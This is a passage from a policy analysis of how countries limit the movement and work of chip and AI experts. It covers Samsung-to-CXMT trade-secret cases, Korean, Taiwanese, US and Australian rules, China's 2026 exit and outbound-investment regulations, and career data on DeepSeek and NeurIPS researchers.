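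ASML told Reuters that it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work". It relies on confidentiality clauses, which forbid former staff to share its secrets but leave them free to work elsewhere. European privacy laws limit how far the company can track people who have left, so it may never learn of a breach. Even if it did, a Dutch judgment would be hard to enforce in China. ASML won $845 million in a trade secrets theft case in 2019, but the former engineer it had accused filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

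A non-compete contract would not have helped much. A Dutch court can cancel or shorten one that is too hard on the employee, and an engineer who retires at 60 can wait for it to expire.

Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reported a China watcher's suggestion that the prototype was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. But the Netherlands had no general law against retired engineers working in China. Its defence ministry told Reuters that it was developing rules that would require "knowledge institutions" to screen personnel before giving them access to sensitive technology. That term usually means universities and research institutes, so the rules may not cover a company like ASML. Screening also comes too late for people who already have the knowledge.

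A Dutch version of the American rule would not have covered many of the recruits either. It would have applied to those who had become Dutch citizens, unless they gave up that citizenship, but not to a Chinese citizen who had worked at ASML for twenty years and then moved home. A limit on Dutch citizens would likewise not have stopped Abdul Qadeer Khan.

### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

South Korean courts have examined recruits in much more detail than anyone has in the Netherlands. CXMT started in 2016 without a proven process for making DRAM. One of its first employees, whom the courts identify only as Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung, where he worked out the cost of equipping chip factories. In August 2016 he and another Samsung veteran presented CXMT's executives with a plan to make 18-nanometre DRAM.

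CXMT needed a process recipe plan, which lists every manufacturing step in order, with the machine and conditions for each. Prosecutors told the court that the company's first version had 536 steps. 이 (2026) reported in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* that the number rose to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation (firing charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts). The Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, as retold by 채 (2026) in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, credits the change to a process designer called Park, who is probably the same man. Investigators concluded that Park had copied Samsung's process by hand onto 12 pages of notes before he left Samsung.

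Jeon told the appeal court in September 2026 that he had been 100% sure the recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this from CXMT's decision in 2018 to order all the machines for a new line at once, for 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion), which he thought no company would risk without a proven recipe. At his first trial, he had denied the charges and argued that engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible.

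On 22 October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence from seven years to five. It found that he had gathered investment data but had not worked directly on development. It also gave him credit for testifying in other CXMT cases, which means he had a reason to give testimony that helped prosecutors. Either side could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

In 2022 Kim, a former Samsung department head who had run CXMT's first development team, came under suspicion in a separate leak of technology for deposition machines. Investigators searched a server and found photographs of Samsung's recipe in a presentation file. In January 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in Kim's case that acquiring, disclosing and using a trade secret can each be a separate crime, even when accomplices pass it among themselves (law firm note, *Korean Supreme Court Recognizes Separate Offenses of “Disclosure”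 and “Acquisition”*, Yoon & Yang, 2026). A retrial that April ended in a sentence of six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

Korean courts have found that Samsung's process information reached CXMT illegally. How much the other recruits knew is still in dispute. Prosecutors charged three leaders of CXMT's second development team in October 2025, and most of the remaining defendants say they did not know the information was stolen. They say engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. Park is in China and wanted through Interpol, and no court has heard his side. The cases were against individuals, not CXMT itself.

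The dispute matters for work restrictions because it concerns whether a recruit has to bring notes or only what he remembers. If the defendants are right, CXMT got most of the process from its recruits' memories, and only a limit on their employment could have prevented that. The prosecutors' account implies that hiring people was not enough, because the recipe was incomplete until Park arrived with his notes. But 12 handwritten pages cannot describe some 600 steps in full. They must have been useful mainly to engineers who already knew most of the process, so CXMT probably needed both the notes and the people.

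CXMT paid recruits at least twice their old salary after tax, and prosecutors say that members of the second team received 1.5 to 3 billion won each (roughly $1 to $2 million) over four to six years. PC Gamer's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment* reports a finding that Jeon received 2.9 billion won over six years. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process. Ten recruits at 3 billion won each would have cost CXMT less than 2% of that, so it could have paid them much more and still saved money if they spared it a large part of the development work.

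The companies also hid what they were doing. Some Korean recruits officially joined a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei through other cities. Jeon confirmed that CXMT instructed staff to send four heart symbols on WeChat if police arrested them or stopped them at a border.

Even with the recruits, CXMT was slow to reach mass production. Prosecutors say CXMT planned to get the recipe in September 2016 and produce 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*. 채 dates mass production of the 18-nanometre chips to 2023, about five years later than planned, though CXMT was selling slightly less advanced memory before then. Jeon may still be right that the leak let the company skip years of research, as TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reported. Without the leak,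 CXMT might not have mass-produced the chips until 2026 or later.

### What Korean law forbids

A Korean engineer may lawfully work for a Chinese chip company, but the Industrial Technology Protection Act restricts what technology the engineer can take along. The government designates "national core technologies", including Samsung's 18-nanometre process, and leaking one abroad carries at least three years in prison. Courts have been interpreting these laws broadly. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ordered that the acquittal of a man who had taken know-how about ultra-pure water, which fabs use to rinse wafers, to a Chinese consulting company be reconsidered (Financial News, *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies*, 2026).

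A second law, in force since August 2022, comes closer to a work restriction. Companies in strategic industries can ask the government to designate key employees as specialists. The company can then sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors, and it can ask for records of their border crossings if it fears a leak. Designation requires the employee's consent, so an engineer who is already planning to leave can refuse.

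Korean courts enforce limits on where people may work inside the country. *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court barred two former Samsung memory designers from working for Samsung's rival SK Hynix until 30 April 2027. A similar order against CXMT's recruits would work only on those who return to Korea or have property there, because CXMT, unlike SK Hynix, can ignore a Korean court.

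Employees can leak secrets before they take a job at a foreign company. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked secrets about image sensors while applying for jobs at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. A ban on taking the job would not have prevented this leak. In another case, a researcher passed wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company after missing a promotion. 서울신문's *승진 탈락하자 반도체 핵심기술 중국에 넘긴 연구원 항소심서 '실형'* (2026) reports that the appeal court upheld his prison term and lengthened those of his accomplices.

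Punishment also comes late. Kim received his latest sentence almost ten years after CXMT got the recipe. In *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology*, Son, Lee and Kim (2026) argue that prosecutors should be able to ask a court to ban the use of leaked technology before they bring charges. Such an order would have little direct effect on a factory in Hefei, though it might keep the products out of Korea. They also propose paying key engineers more and giving older ones a second career at home. The judges who first convicted Jeon doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and they counted this in his favour.

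### Taiwan's travel approvals and recruiter cases

Taiwan is an obvious place for Chinese companies to recruit because it shares a language with China and has many of the world's best chip engineers. It has tried to stop both the recruiters and the engineers. In 2021 its labour ministry told job agencies to stop advertising jobs in China. Chinese companies also need permission to operate in Taiwan, so investigators can pursue an unregistered recruiting office without proving that anyone stole a secret.

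In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment, after searching 34 places and questioning 90 people. It alleged that the chipmaker SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to disguise its Taiwanese office as foreign investment from outside China. These allegations make it likely that Chinese companies were still looking hard for Taiwanese engineers after the US rule, but they do not show how many engineers accepted offers or what they taught.

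Two 2022 amendments apply to the engineers. The first, to the law on relations with mainland China, is an exit control. People who work on core technologies with enough government funding need a committee's approval to travel there, both during the work and for three years afterwards. Violators can be fined up to NT$10 million (over $300,000). Many engineers in private companies do not depend on government money and can travel freely, but the second amendment, to the National Security Act, punishes anyone who takes core-technology secrets for China's benefit with 5 to 12 years in prison. The government's first list of core technologies, from December 2023, included chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below.

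In Taiwan's best-known court case, employees of the American memory company Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary moved to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing DRAM with the Chinese state company Fujian Jinhua. One had downloaded about 900 confidential documents just before resigning, according to Son and colleagues. The rule on travel to China would not have stopped the documents from reaching the joint project, because the engineers changed jobs within Taiwan. UMC admitted trade-secret theft in the United States and paid a $60 million fine. A Taiwanese court also fined UMC and convicted three employees in 2020, though an appeal court later acquitted one of them and reduced the penalties. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

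### Limits on former intelligence and defence staff

The United States and Australia restrict some former government staff much more directly than the Netherlands, Korea or Taiwan restrict chip engineers. Both countries acted after learning that foreign states were hiring people their own governments had trained. Three Americans with intelligence or military backgrounds had done hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges that included providing defense services without a licence. In 2022 Britain warned that about 30 of its former military pilots had gone to train Chinese military pilots.

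| Rule | Who it covers | What it limits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence law of 2022, since amended | Former staff who had access to especially sensitive intelligence | Security-related work for foreign governments and companies they control | 30 months for most countries, permanently for China, Russia and a few others |
| Australia's Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act 2024 | Former defence staff | Unauthorised work for foreign military or government bodies, except those of certain friendly countries | Depends on the person's former job |
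| Taiwan's travel rule of 2022 | People in core technologies with enough government funding | Travel to mainland China without approval | During the work and three years afterwards |
| US chip notice of 2022 | Every U.S. person | Delivering or servicing certain items for advanced Chinese fabs, or authorising deliveries | No end date |

The American and Australian rules have practical advantages over the chip notice. The government was the employer, so it knows who the people are, what they learned and when they left. It can explain the limit before they go, which makes over-compliance less likely. A time limit also suits operational details, which go out of date as agencies change their methods, and 30 months may be long enough for many of them. But Zippe's centrifuge was still years ahead of Western work after his two years in a transition camp, and an EUV engineer's skill could stay valuable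 for longer than that.

A second, much broader part of Australia's law requires citizens and permanent residents, whatever their past jobs, to get permission before training a foreign military in tactics or in the use of certain military technology. Breaching either part carries up to 20 years in prison. Lawmakers evidently thought that a rule covering only former staff would miss some people with dangerous skills, such as civilian flying instructors.

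A government that wanted a similar rule for chip or lithography engineers would have to get names and job histories from private companies. It would also have to compensate the engineers for the lost work, or many would avoid the sensitive jobs. Korea already has the names through its system of designated specialists, but it leaves the limit on where they may work to a private contract.

### Cases that never reach a court or a newspaper

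The known cases are not a representative sample of the engineers who went to China. Investigators found the photographs of Samsung's recipe only while looking into something else. It is also much easier to prove a case against an engineer who took documents than against one who relied on memory. Suppose 200 foreign engineers join Chinese chip companies and 20 of them take documents. If police catch half of those 20 but only one of the other 180, ten of the eleven court cases will involve documents, even though 90% of the recruits took none.

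News reports have a different bias, because a secret prototype attracts more attention than a project where expensive recruits achieved nothing. One failure that did become public was Hongxin Semiconductor, in Wuhan, which hired a former research chief of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, as its head in 2019 and recruited dozens of other TSMC veterans. It ran out of money and dismissed its staff in 2021 without bringing a fab into production. Smaller failures probably go unreported, so the public cases are likely to make a typical recruit's contribution look larger than it is.

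### When only one country restricts its people

These cases show that Chinese companies could find expertise outside the United States. Besides Korean engineers, CXMT hired people from Micron, the German memory companies Qimonda and Infineon, and Taiwan's memory industry. If its American staff had to leave, their colleagues from South Korea, Germany and Taiwan might know the same steps. Such overlap reduces *s* in the earlier formula for delay, the share of critical know-how that only the restricted people hold.

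The cases do not show that Chinese companies hired these people to replace Americans. CXMT's key recruits arrived around 2016 and the drive for lithography experts began in 2019, both before the October 2022 rule. Showing that the rule caused substitution would require hiring records from companies such as YMTC, with a jump in Korean, Taiwanese or Japanese recruits in the jobs that Americans had left. The Taiwanese investigations date from after the rule but do not show which jobs the recruiters wanted to fill.

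How easily a company can replace an American depends on the skill needed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Japan's Kioxia all make advanced flash memory, so YMTC could look for experienced process engineers in at least two other countries. It would have to pay them well, and Korean recruits would risk prosecution if they brought trade secrets. A specialist who has worked only on one American company's machines is harder to replace. Few people know how to make EUV mirrors, so a German limit on Zeiss's former staff might delay China more than an American limit on thousands of ordinary engineers.

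BIS reasoned in 2023 that allied governments had suitable controls or might establish them. Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands do not generally forbid their citizens to service machines in an advanced Chinese fab while working for a Chinese employer. Korea and Taiwan punish people who take secrets, and the Netherlands is still working on screening. The American rule therefore probably raised pay for experienced Korean, Taiwanese and Dutch engineers more than it reduced the skill available to China.

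## Official rules and press reports: China's limits on its own AI and chip experts

While Chinese chipmakers were hiring engineers from Samsung and ASML, Beijing was starting to worry about losing its own experts. It has since published several regulations that limit where Chinese experts may go and what they may teach foreigners. Anonymous sources have also described to journalists a system of travel approvals that goes further than the published law.

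### Travel limits reported since 2025

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed nearly as well as the best American models at an apparently much lower cost. Within weeks, its executives had barred some research staff from travelling abroad freely, three people told the technology news site The Information. Two others said the provincial government had begun screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. DeepSeek itself imposed the travel restrictions, but given how much official attention it was receiving, it may not have acted alone.

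The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports in March, but it wrongly gives the year as 2026 instead of 2025. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs would leak technical information, that American companies would buy valuable inventions, or that Washington would detain executives as bargaining chips. The last fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at American request.

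On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much wider system. People doing "advanced AI work" at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The system covered founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether seniority or job decided who needed approval. China had held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years, but extending controls to private AI companies was new. Employers sometimes present the limits as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, according to The Next Web, so employees may not know who refused a trip.

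On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that China had extended its restrictions further. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need Beijing's permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story. Two sources said officials had already informed several specialists of the change, and the government reportedly plans to add more people over time.

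The accounts are consistent, and each cites several people. But nearly all the coverage from May and September 2026 repeats Bloomberg, so the many headlines rest on only a few independent investigations. Nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it. The system is close to a travel ban if they refuse most trips, but mainly a nuisance and a way to monitor people if they approve almost all of them.

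### The Manus founders and Meta's purchase

The best-documented case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, two Chinese nationals founded Manus in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid US investment restrictions. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion.

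In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people familiar with the matter.

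Nusca reports that Chinese officials demanded in April that Meta unwind its purchase of Manus. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Beijing had forced Meta to cancel it. Cancelling a sale returns the shares and the money, but Meta's staff keep whatever they had already learned from Manus engineers.

Both founders lived in Singapore, and Beijing could hold them only because they came when asked. Chinese founders abroad who know of the case now have a reason to decline such invitations or to stop visiting China. The case also seems to have encouraged some companies to return. The Next Web reports that several Chinese start-ups registered abroad, including the AI company Moonshot, were considering a move back to the mainland. They had seen Beijing block the Manus sale, and they expected officials to make it harder for foreign-registered companies to sell shares in China.

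### What the exit rule of September 2026 says

Six months after the Manus meeting, China brought in a regulation that could cover similar cases. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced Order No. 841 on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September (Hamamoto, 2026, *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*). Article 4 sets out three grounds on which the authorities may bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country. The table uses the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

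| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
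| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

The rule on technology applies only when there has been a violation. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the order for Chinese clients, conclude that the authorities may not bar people from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approval. Prior writes that the restrictions specifically target people who work on batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 does not mention any industry.

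The requirement is still loose, because the violation only has to create a possible danger and the phrase "or other regulations" leaves open which rules count. They might include the investment rules that officials raised with the Manus founders. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese centre for trade security, describes Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans like the founders', even when nobody has broken export-control law. Song and Guan's narrower reading fits the wording better. The difference may matter little in practice, because China's 2012 exit and entry law already lets State Council departments stop anyone they think may endanger national security from leaving the country.

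Officials can also stop a traveller for giving a false reason for a trip. Article 3 requires the reason to be true, lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data, and makes whoever issued an invitation responsible for its contents. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has a job interview at a foreign chip company could be turned back for the false statement, without officers having to show that any technology was at risk.

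Article 6 requires the department that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the "avenues of redress", but it does not name an appeal body or set a deadline. Under China's general administrative law, people can ordinarily ask a department to reconsider its decision and then sue. But the department need not notify the person at all if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and it could easily describe a case about chip or AI technology as a matter of national security. An engineer might then first learn of the ban at the airport, from an officer who may pass on only what the department has supplied.

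HRIC (2026), a newsletter from the group Human Rights in China, highlights the second ground, which lets an embassy and a provincial government judge what a citizen did abroad. Researchers living overseas would learn the result only after coming home.

Order 841 does not explain the approvals Bloomberg described. It punishes people who have broken a rule, whereas the reported system requires people who have broken none, and some of their children, to get permission in advance. Song and Guan distinguish a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's approval procedures and custody of passports. They make this distinction for public officials, but the limits on AI staff seem to be mostly employer controls, unless Beijing has given orders it has not published.

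Song and Guan also advise companies to keep records of what technical staff may discuss abroad, and to review the case of anyone who plans to join a foreign competitor. They recommend particular care with researchers in chips, AI, biomedicine, aerospace and quantum technology. The advice is sensible for a client, but a nervous company will probably cancel some trips that the order allows. American chip engineers faced similar over-compliance in October 2022.

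### Rules on sending staff and giving advice abroad

An exit ban keeps an engineer in China but does not stop the engineer from teaching a foreign company by video call. Other Chinese rules cover that kind of teaching.

The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, Order No. 837, is the clearest about methods. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May 2026, according to Xinhua (2026), and it took effect on 1 July. Under Article 13, in a translation of the State Council's text, investors may not transfer technology whose export China prohibits by any of these means:

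- sending technical staff abroad
- organising people to work in another country
- giving technical guidance across borders
- arranging training across borders

China requires permission to export technology that it restricts but does not ban. A Chinese battery company with a new factory in Hungary could therefore need a licence before its engineers show Hungarian staff how to run a controlled process. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that some Chinese investors may previously have regarded such help as a legal grey area.

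Article 13 applies to investors, including companies and resident individuals. It would not normally apply to an engineer who takes a job at a foreign company without investing in it. It affects individuals through their employers, who decide whether to send them abroad.

The fines in Order 837 are small. A company that makes a prohibited investment and ignores an order to stop can be fined up to 1% of the amount invested, and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) translates the company fine as up to 10%, but the Chinese text printed beside it gives the rate per thousand. Other laws still apply, so a serious leak could lead to prosecution. *Breakdown & Analysis* expresses more concern about the effect on foreign companies than about the fines. A Western manufacturer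 that wants to move production out of China often needs skilled Chinese staff to set up the new plant, and Beijing can now refuse to let them help.

China's closest counterpart to an American work restriction concerned rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. In October 2025 the commerce ministry's notice No. 62 forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to give "any substantial assistance or support" (ChemRadar's translation) to foreign rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more* compared the restriction to BIS's rules. The Chinese restriction was broader than the US chip notice in that the help did not have to involve any listed item. A Chinese metallurgist employed at a magnet factory in Texas would have needed a licence for much of their ordinary work, as an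 American in a foreign weapons programme would under section 744.6. According to ReConnect China, a project at the University of Vienna, the notice exempted public knowledge, basic research and what an ordinary patent application requires.

The notice was in force for about a month. China suspended it in November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists No. 62 among the six suspended notices. China has not repealed No. 62, so the ban on unlicensed help will return in January unless the ministry extends the pause again.

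A month is too short to show whether losing their Chinese specialists hurt foreign magnet makers. The repeated pauses also mean that a metallurgist offered a five-year job in Texas cannot know whether the work will be legal in the spring.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict technologies, not jobs, but it probably covers some services that individuals provide. China's technology import and export regulations treat technical services as a way of exporting technology from China. The broader Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled goods, technology and services that a Chinese citizen supplies to any foreign organisation or person.

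A researcher in Shanghai who taught a Singapore company a listed training method would therefore probably need a licence under either law. For a Chinese researcher already living in Singapore, the need for a licence could depend on which law the final list relies on. Technology already public in papers or open-source releases would be exempt.

### How the Chinese and American approaches differ

China's exit controls keep people in the country and place few limits on their work there, unlike the American chip notice, which doesn't restrict where engineers go but limits what they may do there.

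| | US chip notice | Chinese exit rule (Order 841) | Reported Chinese travel approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every U.S. person, in any country | Chinese citizens who have broken relevant rules | Some AI and chip specialists, and some of their relatives |
| What it limits | Delivering or servicing certain items for advanced Chinese fabs, or authorising deliveries | Leaving China | Leaving China without permission |
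| Published criteria | Detailed, down to types of chip | Broad | None |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation | The ban itself, on top of any penalty for the original violation | Unknown |
| Ways to challenge it | A licence application, which BIS presumes it will refuse for Chinese customers, and very limited court review | Written reasons and redress, except where national security or a criminal case is involved | None made public |

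Each country's method suits where its experts were. Hundreds of Americans were already working at Chinese chip companies in 2022, so closing the US border would not have stopped them. Most of the experts Beijing worries about still live in China, where exit controls can reach them. Exit controls are also easier to enforce, because travellers must pass a border officer, while consulting like Allen Ho's can go unnoticed for years.

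The United States and China both base the duty on citizenship, but it is harder to escape in China. Gerald Yin of AMEC avoided the US rule by giving up his American citizenship. Song and Guan explain that Chinese citizens automatically lose their nationality if they settle abroad and voluntarily take another. People who cannot leave China therefore cannot lose their nationality this way.

Taiwan and Russia have published rules stating whom their exit controls cover and how long the controls last. China has published no such rules for its AI researchers or their spouses.

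International law treats leaving a country differently from working for a particular employer. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may limit this right only by law, and only as far as necessary for aims such as national security. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so China has no treaty obligation to follow the article.

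The UN committee that oversees the covenant wrote in 1999 that a state fails this test if it stops people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The reported approvals would very likely fail it, since they have no published legal basis and depend on what people know or whom they married. Order 841 is easier to defend because it is public and requires a violation. Even so, a ban with no time limit, based on harm that may never happen, would be hard to justify as necessary. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law commits the state to protecting citizens' lawful rights to leave and enter, but this does little to restrain the government because it decides what is lawful.

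The chip notice does not restrict travel, so Article 12 does not prohibit the notice. Objections to the notice concern the freedom to choose one's work.

### Beijing's reasons and the predicted loss of talent

Chinese officials justified Order 841 partly by saying that citizens had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology, endangering China's industrial and technological security. They named no case, according to the translation by Zhitongcaijing (2026). Asia Times (2026) also describes the order's aim as stopping experienced engineers from leaking know-how. For Order 837, officials cited rising geopolitical risks and stronger international competition.

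Anyone can download the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot release, but a download does not include the failed experiments behind them or the judgement of the people who ran those experiments. This tacit knowledge helps explain the concern about losing staff. However, the Manus founders faced questions about investment rules, which suggests that Beijing also wants to keep successful companies, whether or not any secret is at risk.

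Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Prior quotes, thinks the Chinese government is mainly worried about a weak economy and money leaving the country. Those worries would explain recent limits on moving money abroad better than they would explain an approval system for AI researchers.

Critics expect the controls to backfire. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the broadcaster DW that limits on skilled workers would do more damage than limits on capital, because a company would struggle to replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane. Bloomberg suggested in its September report that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

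A 22-year-old graduate in Beijing can still move abroad freely, but at 35, as the head of a research team, the same person may need permission to take their children on holiday abroad. This gives anyone who wants an international career an incentive to leave before becoming important. Researchers already abroad must decide whether to return, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns that going back to China can mean losing the freedom to leave.

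Its author, Alexander Yen, also thinks the restrictions may succeed in keeping key people, and notes that China offers generous funding as well. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing. Charles Lieber, a chemist whom an American court sentenced for concealing his ties to a Chinese talent programme, is rebuilding his research in Shenzhen. Yen opposes copying China's travel limits, but suggests governments could ask for cooling-off periods or repayment from people whose training they funded.

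Neither side has much good evidence. Beijing kept the Manus founders in China and canceled the sale, so the controls can hold particular people and companies, but no public evidence shows that they have prevented a leak of AI know-how. The critics' argument is about incentives, and it has some support from Michigan, where non-compete contracts seem to have driven away some influential inventors. The critics do not yet have a count of Chinese researchers who left early or refused to return because of the controls.

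Emigration in response to the controls would probably not be visible yet. Bloomberg first described the approvals at private companies in May 2026, and by early December Order 841 had been in force for less than three months. Someone who decided to leave because of these measures would probably still be applying for jobs and visas. The Next Web mentions an 89% fall since 2017 in AI specialists moving to the United States, but most of that period came before the controls. The people most likely to leave early are too junior to appear in news reports, so their departures would show up first in career records.

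## Career data: AI researchers and the spread of AI capability

Career records show where leading AI researchers trained and where they work now, but cannot yet show the effect of China's travel limits. Analysts can use them to estimate how many people would be affected if the United States barred Americans from working for Chinese AI labs, as Senator Hawley's bill would have done. The number is probably small. It is much harder to find out how much those people know that their colleagues don't.

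### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek names the researchers behind its papers, which makes it the easiest Chinese lab to study. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of those behind the first five. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that added the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models.

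| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors whose affiliations are known | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 13 |

The American connections are probably weaker than these figures suggest. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that can confuse people who share a name. Their 2025 list of the DeepSeek authors' American employers and universities includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas, all unlikely employers of language-model engineers. It also records the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving between China and the United States several times, while press profiles describe a career spent entirely in China.

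The V3 paper of December 2024 credits 197 people, but not all of them are researchers. Thirty labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true share leaving for China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

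The sample also leaves out everyone who first came to the United States after 2019, and younger people now have better reasons to stay in China. The share of China-educated NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions rose from 37% in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). About three-fifths now also do their further studies in China, according to a separate analysis by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

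Ma and Yang used a much larger sample than earlier trackers, covering 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The career histories came from OpenReview, the site where researchers submit their papers. The researchers entered the histories themselves, and AI tools processed them with human checks, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). In 2025, 41% of the sample worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States led with 46% to China's 27%.

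NeurIPS authors are an imperfect proxy for AI lab staff. Peking University and Tsinghua University employ more of these authors than any company does, and many engineers who run training at companies seldom publish.

### What the 30-to-1 figure measures

In October 2026, newspapers reported one of Ma and Yang's results, a 30-to-1 ratio. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described it as one researcher in China who had "made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further, saying that one researcher had moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese working in America.

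Ma and Yang define origin by first degree. Their ratio compares people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States with people with an American first degree who work in China. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China, where he founded the AI company Moonshot. Because his first degree is Chinese, he isn't counted among the American-origin researchers working in China. Returnees like him worry Washington most, and the ratio leaves out nearly all of them. It also measures where people were in 2025, not how many moved that year.

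The ratio implies that the sample included at most about 60 American-educated researchers working in China. About 5,860 people in the sample (57%) had a Chinese first degree, and 31% of them, about 1,820, worked outside China. Even if all 1,820 were in the United States, one American-educated researcher in China for every 30 of them would be about 60 people. Some of those researchers will be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home.

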